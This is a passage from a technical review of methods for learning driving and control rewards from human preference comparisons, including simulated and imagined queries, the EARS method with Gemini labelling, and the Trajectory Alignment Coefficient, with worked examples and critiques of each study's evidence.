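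One network converts the questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same for segments of the person's driving. Training makes the two lists similar when they come from the same driver and different when they don't. The planner then takes the questionnaire's list as an input and learns to drive as that person would. It needs only the questionnaire for a new person, so it can adapt to someone whose driving is not in the training data.

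Wang and colleagues trained on 25 drivers, held out five, and report detailed results for two drivers from each group. Their alignment score is the share of test routes on which a program assigns the car's driving to the right cluster of similar drivers. Ten evaluators also rated, from 1 to 10, how closely the car's driving resembled the person's own.

| Driver | In the training data? | Alignment score | Similarity rating |
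|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.92 | 8.7 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.92 | 8.3 |
| 3 | No | 0.83 | 7.8 |
| 4 | No | 0.83 | 8.0 |

An earlier method, which sets its balance of speed and comfort from each driver's records, scored between 0.25 and 0.58 on alignment. The small drop for unseen drivers, from 0.92 to 0.83, is encouraging, but each score covers only 12 routes, so the difference is a single route. Recognising a driver's cluster is also easier than recognising the individual driver, and four drivers are too few to show how well a questionnaire predicts driving style in general.

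The study also supports reusing road logs less than its small dataset suggests. Wang and colleagues needed a simulator to put different people in the same situation, which ordinary logs cannot do. They also measured whether the car drives like its owner, who may want a calmer style when someone else is driving. Copying a bold style can also reduce safety. When the team told the planner to drive aggressively in emergency-braking scenes, the overall driving score for driver 1 fell from 95 to 84.

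### How far a planner's proposals reach

Any method that gets its alternatives from a planner is limited to the trajectories the planner generates. Yang and colleagues note that planners trained by imitation tend to stay close to their demonstrations, and that re-ranking cannot recover a trajectory the planner never sampled. They suggest testing for this limit by drawing more candidates and keeping the best. If performance soon stops improving, the problem is probably the range of candidates rather than how they are judged.

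If a planner gives a useful manoeuvre a probability of 1 per cent and draws 12 independent trajectories per scene, the manoeuvre appears in about 11 per cent of scenes, or roughly 230 of the 2,037 that Xu, Jerfel and colleagues used for training. If the probability is one in 10,000, it appears in only two or three scenes. The planner then learns almost nothing about that manoeuvre, even if the VLM judges every scene perfectly.

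Ren and colleagues' results fit this concern. Choosing among the deployed planner's own 32 trajectories raised the success rate by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 587 scenes. Adding random variants and earlier corrections raised it by almost 11. Much of the benefit therefore came from candidates that the planner hadn't proposed, some of them based on what a human driver did next.

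More recorded driving doesn't necessarily make the proposals more varied. When Li and colleagues increased the pretraining data from 810,000 samples to 6 million, the planner became more accurate, but the diversity of its proposals fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Developers can counter this by having the planner make a proposal for each of several manoeuvres, as some of the systems in Yang and colleagues' survey do. Random variation helps up to a point. In Ren and colleagues' tests, removing the random variants cut the success rate from 81 to 73 per cent, but increasing them from three to five per trajectory also lowered it, to 79 per cent.

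Using a VLM as the judge adds a separate limit, because its consistent preferences, like the bad habits that drivers share, do not average out over many labels. If the VLM favours longer gaps than passengers want, 11 comparisons per scene will teach the planner to keep those longer gaps. Developers can correct this only by comparing the VLM's judgments with people's, in unusual scenes as well as ordinary ones. They would therefore still need human labels, though perhaps fewer of them.

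Fleet takeovers don't need a substitute for a human judge, and they show what the deployed planner does. But according to Yang and colleagues, developers still mostly use them as a fixed dataset for one round of training. Like other old comparisons, they become less useful as the planner improves, and recording more requires someone to supervise the new version on the road. Ren and colleagues themselves propose generating scenarios for extremely rare cases.

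As with Waymo's rated paths, there is no record of what would have happened if the car had taken the alternative, even a well-chosen one. Ren and colleagues move the driver's correction earlier but leave all other traffic on its recorded path, and they describe the results as proposals, not physically consistent rollouts. Their closed-loop test updates the car's position and camera images as it drives, but the surrounding vehicles still follow their recorded paths.

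## The view that trajectories for comparison should be simulated

To see how traffic would have responded to an overtake, a developer needs a model of the environment, either a hand-written simulator or a model learned from data. Some researchers argue that such models should also supply the trajectories people compare. A model can run manoeuvres that nobody is allowed to try on a road, such as pulling out 15 metres ahead of a faster car, and it can replay a rare scene with any number of variations. The learning algorithm can then generate comparisons that target its remaining uncertainty about people's preferences, instead of searching a log for a useful pair.

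### Questions that split the possibilities

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, synthesised pairs of driving trajectories in a simulator whose rules of motion the learner knew. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same position, and the other car moves the same way in both. The learner chooses this scenario and the two ways of driving through it.

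Simulation helps with the driver who waited behind the truck in the first situation and overtook when the lane was nearly empty. Her answers put the ratio of her speed weight to her distance weight between 1 and 2.4, and a log may contain no situation that narrows this range. A simulator can adjust the traffic until overtaking gives a distance total of 430, an average gap of 21.5 metres. Waiting and overtaking then score equally at a ratio of 1.7, so either answer removes half the range. If she always answers according to her weights, ten questions that each halve the remaining range shrink it about a thousandfold.

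With more than two features, the learner starts by treating every set of weights up to a fixed length as equally plausible. Each answer then multiplies the plausibility of a set of weights by the Bradley-Terry probability that someone with those weights would give that answer. The total plausibility lost is the *volume removed*. The learner doesn't know in advance which answer it will get, so it looks for a pair that removes a lot of volume either way:

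maximise min{ E[1 − σ(w · ΔΦ)], E[1 − σ(−w · ΔΦ)] }

Here E averages over the weights that are still plausible, and ΔΦ is again the difference in feature totals. The search covers only differences that two drivable trajectories can produce in the same scenario.

The two averages add up to 1, so the highest possible value is one half, when the learner considers both answers equally likely. Two identical trajectories also give one half, because σ(0) is one half, although the answer would be worthless. In practice, Sadigh and colleagues update the weights with a simpler function, min(1, exp(±w · ΔΦ)), under which an identical pair removes nothing.

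Volume removal became a popular way to choose questions, according to *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), which instead selects them by information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H measures uncertainty. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's weights. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but the learner finds hard to predict. Two overtakes with gaps of 21.5 and 21.6 metres score badly because anyone choosing between them would be close to guessing.

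Sadigh and colleagues pick the best next question each time without planning ahead. They prove that, with about three times as many questions as the best possible plan, this method removes at least 95 per cent of the volume that plan would remove. The proof does not account for errors in sampling the weights or the risk that the search for a pair stops at a poor local optimum.

They tested the method on a simulated road with two cars and five features: distance from the road's edges, lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from the other car. A program with hidden weights answered the questions. The learner approached those weights faster than versions that drew scenarios at random or picked the best question from a fixed sample. The random version fell further behind (a paired t statistic of 122, against 35 for the fixed sample), so choosing questions well mattered more than synthesising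 them. Synthesis did not help when the learner could ask about feature differences not derived from trajectories.

In the user study, each participant answered ten questions and then rated the resulting driving on a seven-point scale. Participants preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered versions. However, the learned weights were very similar for most participants, so the study doesn't show that the method can capture personal taste. Sadigh and colleagues attribute the similarity to the limits of their features and simulator.

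Later researchers tried to learn more from each participant. In an in-lab study of driving style, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about individual features to the comparisons. The learned reward came significantly closer to people's own preferences than a reward learned from comparisons alone. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) points out that passengers' evaluations of different trajectories remain costly and slow to collect. Learning more from each participant therefore helps even when trajectories are easy to generate.

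### Revealing and believable queries

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, dropped the assumption that the learner knows the rules of motion. Their method, ReQueST, first collects trajectories without asking anyone to judge them. It uses these to learn which starting states are likely and how each action changes the state. Together, these give a probability p(τ) for any trajectory. ReQueST then invents a trajectory to ask about by solving

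maximise J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how useful a label would be, and λ sets how much the learner cares whether the trajectory could happen.

Suppose one candidate shows the car overtaking with a gap of 18 metres and has a usefulness of 0.3 and a log probability of −2. Another shows the car jumping sideways through the truck and has a usefulness of 0.6 and a log probability of −30. If λ is zero, the learner asks about the jump. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.1 and −2.4, so it asks about the overtake. The choice switches at a λ of about 0.011. Reddy and colleagues use λ = ∞ for a strict version in which the learned model determines every state after the first.

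With a low λ, the learner can ask about states missing from its data, but its queries may make no sense to the person judging them. Raising λ keeps the queries believable but also close to what the environment has already produced.

ReQueST uses four versions of J, each of which produces a different kind of query. These are the results in Car Racing, a video game with one car on a track seen from above:

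| What the learner maximises | What the car does in the query | Purpose of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several reward networks | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down | Settles cases the networks dispute |
| Predicted reward | Follows the road and takes a turn | Exposes behaviour the reward overrates |
| Predicted reward, with the sign reversed | Leaves the road as quickly as possible | Adds unsafe examples |
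| Distance from earlier queries | Stands still | Adds variety |

The query with the highest predicted reward addresses the problem from the cruise-control example, where training exploited the missing distance weight. ReQueST searches for such behaviour before the car drives anywhere and shows it to a person, who labels each step good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing trajectories. Reddy and colleagues say comparisons could work too.

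In a navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines used only real rollouts in their queries, from either a random policy or the best policy under the current reward. Neither baseline learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

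The navigation result is weaker evidence for learned models than it looks, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of motion for this task by hand. They also set λ to zero, so queries could include any position on the map, even ones the agent couldn't reach in a single step. They describe the set-up as a sanity check in which unrealistic queries should perform best. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, the baselines matched or outperformed ReQueST. Synthetic queries therefore help mainly when the agent will later face situations that don't arise in training, such as rare events in driving.

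Car Racing is closer to driving, because the learner had to predict images from experience. ReQueST again beat both baselines, whose queries were repetitive and seldom showed the car off the road. It also beat random sampling from the same learned model, so part of the gain came from how it chose queries. Removing the deliberately bad driving reduced performance the most, which supports the argument that the learner needs examples nobody would want to record.

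The best setting in this game was λ = ∞. Even at high finite values of λ, the optimiser produced incomprehensible images, so Reddy and colleagues started each query from a state the car had really visited. The least inventive queries therefore worked best in the most realistic test. A program supplied all the labels, so the test doesn't show how well people would judge the generated images. The game also had no traffic that could respond to the car.

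### Comparing policies that might be best

Car Racing's model learned from a car driving at random, which a developer can't allow on a road. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a fixed log with no rewards and no chance to collect more. Their method, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

1. Fit a model of how the environment responds to actions, and estimate where that model is unreliable.
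2. Collect the reward functions that fit the labels so far. For each one, find the policy that scores best in a pessimistic version of the model.
3. From these policies, choose the two whose rollouts the candidate rewards disagree about most. Run both in the model and ask a person which result is better.
4. Update the rewards and repeat. When the labels run out, train a final policy with penalties for uncertainty about both the reward and the environment.

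The method is optimistic about rewards, exploring any policy that could still be the best, but pessimistic about the environment. Pace and colleagues consider it a waste of labels to compare two terrible policies if neither could be the final choice, even though the comparison would reveal something about the reward.

They prove that, with high probability, the final policy's shortfall from the best one is at most about

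H · R_max · C_T / √N_o + κ / √N_p

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps, R_max the highest possible trajectory score, N_o the number of recorded transitions and N_p the number of labels. C_T measures how well the log covers the best policy for the purpose of learning the environment's responses.

If people instead compare pairs taken from the log, the second term has another factor, C_R, which measures how well the log covers the best policy's rewards. It can be very large because preferences concern whole trajectories. Simulating the pairs removes C_R, since the learner can run the policies it needs to compare, but C_T remains, so the log must still contain data on how the environment responds to the best policy's actions.

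A better model also reduces the number of labels needed. If the model alone causes a shortfall of ε_T and the developer can accept a total shortfall of ε, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)². Suppose the acceptable shortfall is 20 points. A model that causes 15 of them requires nine times as many labels as a model that causes 5. If the model causes all 20, the bound gives no guarantee for any number of labels.

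Like Ren and Xie's bound, this one is too loose to predict actual numbers. For Bradley-Terry preferences, κ grows exponentially with the range of scores, reaching about 485 million when R_max is 20. In the experiments, far fewer labels were enough to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale of 100:

| Task | Most uncertain pairs from the log | Pairs simulated in the learned model | Pairs from the true environment |
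|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze of four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Simulated pairs saved 65 per cent of the labels in the sepsis task, but only 23 to 30 per cent in the grid world, the maze and the running-robot task. Access to the true environment cut the number of labels needed for sepsis by a further two thirds, partly because the learner could improve its model as it went. Sepsis is the closest of these tasks to insulin dosing. Pace and colleagues note that simulation is also practical for hospitals because doctors can judge synthetic patients without seeing anyone's records.

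The method is less useful for producing dangerous trajectories. If a log contains no overtakes into 15-metre gaps, pessimism steers both the questions and the final policy away from them. The car then avoids short gaps because its model is unreliable there, without anyone having to say they are bad. This is safe as long as the car can detect where its model is unreliable, but the car never learns whether people would accept a 15-metre gap when the alternative is worse.

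### Changing the scene as well as the driving

Two people with different preferences may behave identically in one environment and differently in another. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches over environments as well as trajectories. Sadigh and colleagues' learner already chose the cars' starting positions and the other car's actions. CRED can also change the physical setting, such as the wind during a landing or the surface of a street. For a car, the equivalent might be rain, which lengthens braking distances and could reveal different preferences in two drivers who keep the same gap on a dry road.

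The inner part of CRED draws many sets of weights from those that are still plausible and keeps a varied selection. It computes the best trajectory for each set and picks the pair with the highest information gain, F. The outer part looks for the environment θ in which that best pair tells the learner most:

maximise over θ [ maximise over τ¹, τ² F(τ¹, τ²; θ) ]

Trying every environment would take too long, so CRED fits a statistical model to the values of F found so far and uses the model to choose the next environment.

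Tung and colleagues tested CRED on a simulated lunar lander, a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table and a delivery robot choosing a route through streets. CRED questioned ten simulated users per task, and the rewards it learned had correlations of 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 with the true ones. One baseline kept the environment fixed and took its queries from the best policy under the current reward estimate, with some random exploration. Its correlation levelled off at around 0.6, and it stopped producing informative questions after about eight rounds.

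Choosing environments at random generally did worse than CRED's search, but random routes in random environments did well in the simulated delivery task. These routes didn't have to reach the destination, so they varied more, but people found them harder to interpret.

In a study with 25 people, each participant answered six questions per task and method. Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, so that they could check the answers against a known reward:

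| Method | Median correlation, table | Median correlation, delivery | Ease of choosing, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Policy for the current estimate, fixed environment | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

The gap between 0.97 and 0.75 on the table task was not statistically significant, but CRED's other advantages in correlation were. These results are better evidence than ReQueST's that people can answer synthetic questions. But following an instruction to avoid asphalt is easier than working out how much risk one would accept to save a minute, and six questions gave only a rough estimate of even the assigned delivery preference. CRED also needs an environment it can alter freely. On a road, the variables most worth altering would often be other drivers' attention and willingness to give way, which are hard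 to model. CRED's nested search also takes a lot of computation, and simulating traffic would make each step slower.

### The recordings behind the simulator

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' concern that a good simulator often requires a lot of real-world data applies to all these methods. Engineers can calculate a car's own motion from its weight, tyres and brakes, but they need recordings to learn how other people respond to it. If the log contains no 15-metre cut-ins, a learned simulator has to extrapolate what the driver behind would do, just as a reward network has to extrapolate how bad the cut-in is. Simulation may then only move the data shortage from the reward network to the simulator.

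Reddy and colleagues say the main practical limitation of their method is that dynamics are hard to learn from existing data in complex visual environments. But they note that the same dynamics model can be used for any number of later tasks. The way a driver brakes when someone pulls out doesn't depend on what the passengers in the other car prefer, so a company could train one model, use it for every customer, and keep it when customers change their minds. The recordings used for training also need no labels, and Reddy and colleagues suggest adding safe expert demonstrations and examples of past failures.

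This reply is somewhat persuasive for driving. A fleet's sensors record how traffic reacts to the fleet's own cars and to other drivers' cut-ins. All of this data can train a simulator, even if nobody would choose it as an example of good driving. The learner also doesn't need recordings of two manoeuvres from the same starting point, because one recording of a driver braking for a short gap improves every simulated comparison involving similar gaps.

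But the advantage is smaller for rare manoeuvres. If the best policy enters short gaps a hundred times as often as the logged drivers did, C_T in Pace and colleagues' bound can be as high as 100. The error from the model is proportional to C_T/√N_o, so matching the error of a log with perfect coverage could take 10,000 times as many transitions.

The experiments give limited support for learning dynamics from careful driving alone. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations, but they used random driving for Car Racing. Pace and colleagues varied the log in a toy problem and needed many more labels when it was small or covered the best policy poorly. Logs of nearly optimal behaviour worked best, but a log of perfectly optimal behaviour made learning harder because it had too little variety. Logs from a fleet of excellent drivers could have the same weakness.

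Driving *world models*, which generate what a car's cameras would see after each action, are larger versions of the model in Car Racing. Their video can look realistic and still show another driver reacting in the wrong way. A clip in which the driver behind brakes smoothly may look as convincing as one in which she notices too late. To find out which is more accurate, developers have to compare the model's output with real near-misses that they kept out of its training, and few logs contain many near-misses.

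An inaccurate simulator does less harm to the reward than to the policy. Suppose that one short-gap overtake in ten ends in a collision in reality, but only one in a thousand does in the simulator. A person who watches a simulated collision can still validly judge it far worse than waiting, so the learner can give collisions the right weight even though the simulator produces too few of them. A policy trained in that simulator would still overtake too often, because the simulator understates the risk by a factor of a hundred. Recordings of how drivers react can correct that error, but better preference labels can't.

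The separation is less clear when a neural network computes the reward directly from images. The network may then learn little about real scenes from labels on distorted or impossible ones, which people may not know how to judge. Long sequences of decisions can be hard to judge even when the simulation is accurate. Reddy and colleagues give drug treatment and public transport as examples where a person may be unable to tell from a trajectory whether the agent did well.

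## The view that preferences can be learned from imagined outcomes alone

If a person can correctly judge how bad a crash is in a simulator that gets the risk of crashing wrong, she may not need a simulator. On this view, a reward function only describes how someone trades one outcome against another. Researchers can therefore describe two outcomes to her, ask which is better, and fit the function's weights to her answers. For example, a passenger can say how many minutes she would give up for a smoother ride without anyone having to drive either version.

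A linear reward supports this view because the two drives being compared affect the weights only through ΔΦ, the difference in their feature totals. An invented ΔΦ therefore works as well as a recorded one. The learner can also choose an invented ΔΦ freely, which solves the coverage problem of the cruise-control log.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues turned the idea into a method called Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS). Volume removal uses only differences that two drivable trajectories could produce, and ReQueST can favour trajectories that are likely under its model. EARS has neither restriction, so its imagined trajectories may be physically impossible.

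### From a task description to a question

EARS starts with two copies of a language model, Google's Gemini 3. One plays a stakeholder, a person with an interest in how the system behaves, and the other plays a facilitator. They receive a short description of the task and Python code that defines what the system can observe. Following a fixed series of prompts, they list the objectives people might have, discard those that can't be measured from the observations, and write a Python function for each of the others. Each function is a reward feature, and the number of features depends on the conversation.

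The stakeholder model also guesses the range of each feature at a single step, and another call to the model converts this into a range for a whole run. A traffic run has 300 steps, so a feature between 0 and 1 at each step has a total between 0 and 300. A feature that marks a failure is still either 0 or 1 for the whole run.

An imagined trajectory is a list of totals, one per feature, drawn at random from these ranges. EARS draws many of them and picks the pair whose ranking is most uncertain given the answers so far. The two can differ in at most two features, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect simple trade-offs to be easier to judge. A person, a program or a language model then chooses the better one, and the process repeats. Applying the fitted weights to the outputs of the Python functions gives a reward for every step of a real run.

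Random draws alone would waste most of the questions. One of the pandemic rewards in the EARS experiments treats one more percentage point of the population in critical condition as equivalent to the strictest lockdown. If both features run from 0 to 1 at each step, critical cases decide nearly every random comparison, and strictness outweighs them in only about one pair in 150. EARS must therefore draw enough candidates to find the rare pairs that show how the reward weighs critical cases against strictness.

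### Narrowing the weights

Suppose a passenger's true weights are 1 for speed and 0.1 for headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead. As before, the totals add up one reading per second for 20 seconds. EARS first offers her 10 more units of speed for 80 fewer units of headway. The car would average half a metre per second faster and follow 4 metres closer. Her score would change by 10 − 8 = +2, so she accepts. As long as she values speed, this means

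10w₁ − 80w₂ > 0, so w₂/w₁ < 10/80 = 0.125

The next offer is the same gain in speed for 120 fewer units of headway, or 6 metres on average. Her score would change by 10 − 12 = −2, so she refuses, which means w₂/w₁ > 10/120, or about 0.083. Her two answers put the ratio between 0.083 and 0.125 without anyone driving. Her answer to an offer of (+10, −96) would halve that range.

EARS uses a criterion other than an even split. The version that assumes error-free answers finds the largest and smallest values of w · ΔΦ across all the weights that fit the answers so far. If both values have the same sign, the pair scores zero because the answer is already known. Otherwise, its score is the difference between them.

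EARS limits each weight to between −1 and 1. With the speed weight at 1, the values for (+10, −96) run from −2 to +2, and those for (+8.1, −96) run from −3.9 to +0.1. Both ranges span 4, although nearly every remaining ratio predicts that the second offer will be refused. Doubling both numbers in an offer doubles its score, so the rule favours large trade-offs, which may be hard for a person to picture.

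The other version allows for Bradley-Terry noise. It trains ten small networks on the answers, picks the pair on which the networks' predicted probabilities vary most, and finally fits a single set of weights with cross-entropy loss.

### Three domains, six target rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which compares how two reward functions order the same trajectories. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, define it as

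TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the same order under both rewards, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ and Y₀ are the numbers of pairs tied under only one reward. TAC runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, 0.90 means that 95 per cent of pairs are in the same order, and 0 means that half are, as expected from random ordering.

Each test used 500 simulated trajectories from the same starting state, produced by policies at different stages of training on the true reward. Each of the three domains had two target rewards, written for earlier research:

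- In the pandemic task, a policy sets lockdown levels for 192 steps. The first target penalises critical cases, strict rules, changes of level and tightening the rules while infections are low. The second leaves out the last of these.
- In the glucose task, a policy doses insulin for 5,760 steps. The first target minimises health risk and insulin use, and the second minimises the cost of insulin and emergency care.
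- In the traffic task, a policy controls a fleet of automated cars. The first target weighs smooth acceleration as well as speed and headway, and the second counts only speed.

The main baseline had Gemini write the whole reward function as code. Such methods usually improve the code by testing it in the environment, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed that step to keep the comparison fair. They tested Gemini with no description of the objectives, with a "realistic" description such as a careful person might write, and with a "privileged" one. Another model wrote the privileged description after reading the code of the true reward, and included exchange rates between the objectives.

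In the most practical test, EARS used the same descriptions. Gemini read one and answered each comparison three times, and the majority decided. These are the TAC scores with the privileged descriptions, averaged over three runs:

| Target reward | Gemini writes the reward | EARS, with Gemini answering |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with the penalty for needless tightening | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
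| Glucose, health | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed against headway and smoothness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS scored higher on five of the six targets, with the largest gains on health in the glucose task and on the first pandemic target. More detail didn't reliably help Gemini write a reward. On the first pandemic target, Gemini's reward scored −0.08 with no description, −0.37 with the realistic one and −0.14 with the privileged one. EARS also outscored direct prompting on glucose with the realistic descriptions, by 0.85 to 0.27 for health and 0.89 to 0.79 for cost.

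The traffic results are less encouraging. The speed-only target involves no trade-off, and Gemini matched it perfectly by writing the reward directly. On the target that weighs speed against headway, EARS scored 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, so its ordering may be no better than random. With the realistic description, EARS scored about zero, while prompting scored 0.27.

A vague description may be part of the reason EARS did badly. The realistic description gives no exchange rates between speed, smoothness and safe gaps, only an instruction that the fleet find a "sweet spot" between them. But EARS also did badly with the privileged description, which does give the rates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that when the answers came from the true reward, EARS substantially outperformed prompting wherever prompting had done poorly. This suggests the problem lay more in Gemini's answers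 than in the features.

The traffic target is also a questionable standard. It gives a collision a reward of zero, but a step without a collision can score below zero. If the fleet earns half the available speed reward and its average acceleration or braking is 1 metre per second squared, the step scores at most 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The target therefore ranks that step below a crash, and a perfect TAC would mean EARS had reproduced this fault.

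### A labeller fitted to the test

In a second set of experiments, the answers came from the true reward rather than from Gemini. With 2,000 noisy answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic targets, 0.74 and 0.71 on glucose, and 0.90 on traffic speed.

The true reward is a function of real steps, so it can't score an imagined trajectory, which has none. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained a stand-in that converts feature totals into a score. They chose the version that best reproduced the true order of the 500 trajectories they would later use to calculate TAC, then used it to answer the questions generated by EARS.

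The experiment therefore shows that EARS can recover the preferences of a stand-in labeller that was fitted to the test trajectories. It is weaker evidence of how the learned reward would rank new trajectories. Fitting the stand-in on half of the trajectories and calculating TAC on the other half would be a cleaner test. The stand-in also has to extrapolate to imagined totals unlike those of any real run, where it may not match the true reward.

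The experiments with Gemini's answers avoid this problem, though the descriptions given to Gemini were still derived from the true reward. On the glucose task, EARS scored higher with Gemini's answers than with 2,000 answers from the stand-in. The stand-in's answers contained deliberate noise, which may explain some of the difference.

### Whether imagination or better features did the work

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared EARS with two methods that learn from trajectories generated in simulation. Both trained a neural network on pairs of these trajectories, labeled using the true reward. One, which they call Offline-RLHF, received the measurements from every step, and the other received only their totals. EARS needed substantially fewer labels than Offline-RLHF and tended to match or outperform the method that used totals. The two methods had an advantage over EARS because their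 trajectories came from policies trained on the true reward.

EARS used better features than its competitors, which worked with raw observations, so its results don't by themselves show that imagined trajectories are as good as real ones. In the glucose task, 96 observed values at each of 5,760 steps would give Offline-RLHF about 553,000 inputs, far too many to learn from a few thousand labels. The method that used totals avoided this problem but still had to learn which observations mattered.

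Another of their experiments shows how much the features contribute. In it, EARS skipped the conversation between the two models and drew imagined totals for the raw observations. The TAC scores fell sharply:

| Target reward | Features from the conversation | Raw observations |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with the penalty for needless tightening | 0.73 | −0.42 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.94 | −0.05 |
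| Glucose, health | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Glucose, cost | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the learner keeps selecting queries about irrelevant observations, whose weights remain uncertain but don't affect the objective. Imagined trajectories are therefore useful only after someone has found a short list of relevant features. The experiments don't compare real pairs with imagined ones using the same features and linear reward, which would be the most informative comparison.

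### What a rank correlation can miss

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train a policy on any of the learned rewards. They say this would have required a lot of computation, and argue that TAC is more informative because it uses all the test trajectories instead of only the ones a reward ranks highest. But they had already trained policies on the true rewards to produce the test trajectories, so one more training run per target seems feasible.

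The highest-ranked trajectories matter most, because training searches for them. Suppose 13 of the 500 trajectories contain a crash, and the learned reward ranks all 13 above every safe drive but orders everything else correctly. A car trained on this reward would learn to crash, yet only 13 × 487 = 6,331 of the 124,750 pairs are in the wrong order, and TAC is still about 0.90.

The test trajectories also come from policies being trained on the true reward, so they may not include behaviour that a policy would discover by exploiting a learned reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* describes a related failure in ordinary RLHF, where the original policy behaves well but a new one trained from scratch on the same learned reward does not. In RLHF, people at least see the original policy's rollouts and can correct the reward, whereas EARS saves money by leaving out such rollouts.

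There is some evidence that a higher TAC leads to better policies. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to adjust the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All of them saw how their weights scored 15 pairs of trajectories that an expert had compared, and six also saw the TAC. Policies trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five (p = 0.04). The six who saw the TAC also reported a 30 per cent lower workload, but still changed their weights 44 times on average. The result supports using TAC as a guide during design, but the study was too small to show that a high score makes a reward safe to train on.

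### Cutting the possible weights in half

EARS used 1,000 or 2,000 answers per reward, too many to ask of one passenger. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a way to choose questions that should require far fewer answers. A person first lists a task's objectives and repeatedly asks why each one matters. This shows, for instance, that avoiding traffic and roadworks are both ways to save time. The person then picks measurable variables for the underlying objectives, such as trip duration in seconds.

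An algorithm then removes redundant variables. It treats a variable as covered if it is in the reward or if all its direct causes are covered, and finds the lowest-cost set that covers everything important. If trip time depends only on the route and the speed, a reward that includes both can leave out time. But a reward that covers a cause may still give the wrong weight to its effect. On a 10-kilometre trip, going from 10 to 20 metres per second saves 500 seconds and going from 20 to 30 saves only 167, but a linear weight on speed rewards both changes equally.

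The chosen variables can also fail to capture danger. Shi and Knox's driving example uses peak acceleration or jerk as a proxy for collisions. By that measure, a car that moves into a 15-metre gap without anyone braking looks as safe as one that waits for a larger gap.

The last step fits the weights. Initially, every set of weights between 0 and 1 is possible. These sets form a cube with one dimension per variable, and each comparison divides it with a flat cut. The learner finds a central point of the remaining region and invents two trajectories whose comparison makes a cut through that point. In the passenger's case, the centre of the range from 0.083 to 0.125 is about 0.104, which gives the offer of (+10, −96). The number of questions needed is

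O(n log κ), where κ = nR/ε

Here n is the number of variables, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the permitted error. With three variables, R = 1 and an error of 0.01, κ is 300 and n log κ is about 17, using natural logarithms. With 15 features, as in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, n log κ rises to only about 110. The O hides an unknown constant, so these figures show how the number of questions grows but don't predict how many a person would have to answer. Abbeel and Ng's bound required about 19,200 demonstrations, though for a different guarantee.

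Shi and Knox ran no experiments, and their bound assumes that every answer reflects the true weights.

### When an answer is wrong

Shi and Knox stress that their method never produces conflicting constraints. Each question divides the region of weights that are still possible, so some weights remain whichever answer the person gives. This is an advantage if she never makes a mistake. But a wrong answer removes her true weights, and later answers can't contradict it because the learner only asks about the weights that remain.

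The offer of (+10, −96) is worth 0.4 to the passenger, so under the Bradley-Terry model she accepts it only 60 per cent of the time. If she refuses, the learner places the ratio between 0.104 and 0.125, which excludes the true value of 0.1. Further questions then narrow the range within the wrong half, so the final estimate looks precise even though it is wrong.

Such close questions become more common as the range shrinks. Even if each answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting 17 in a row right is only 42 per cent. If each answer has a 90 per cent chance, it falls to 17 per cent. Asking each of those questions five times and taking the majority answer would raise the 17 per cent to about 86 per cent, but it would take 85 questions. This works only if her mistakes are independent, not if she consistently underestimates the danger of short gaps.

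The learner could make each answer more reliable by enlarging the trade-off. Distance in the overtaking example is capped at 30 metres, so the largest possible version of this offer is (+62.5, −600). It is worth 2.5 to the passenger, and she would accept it 92 per cent of the time. But she would have to imagine going from a 30-metre gap to no gap at all. People's judgement may be least reliable for such extreme changes, although the model predicts that their answers will be most reliable there.

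EARS has the same weakness when it assumes that every answer is correct, since it also favors pairs that the remaining weights rank differently. Its Bradley-Terry version fits the weights to all the answers at once, so later answers can outweigh a mistake.

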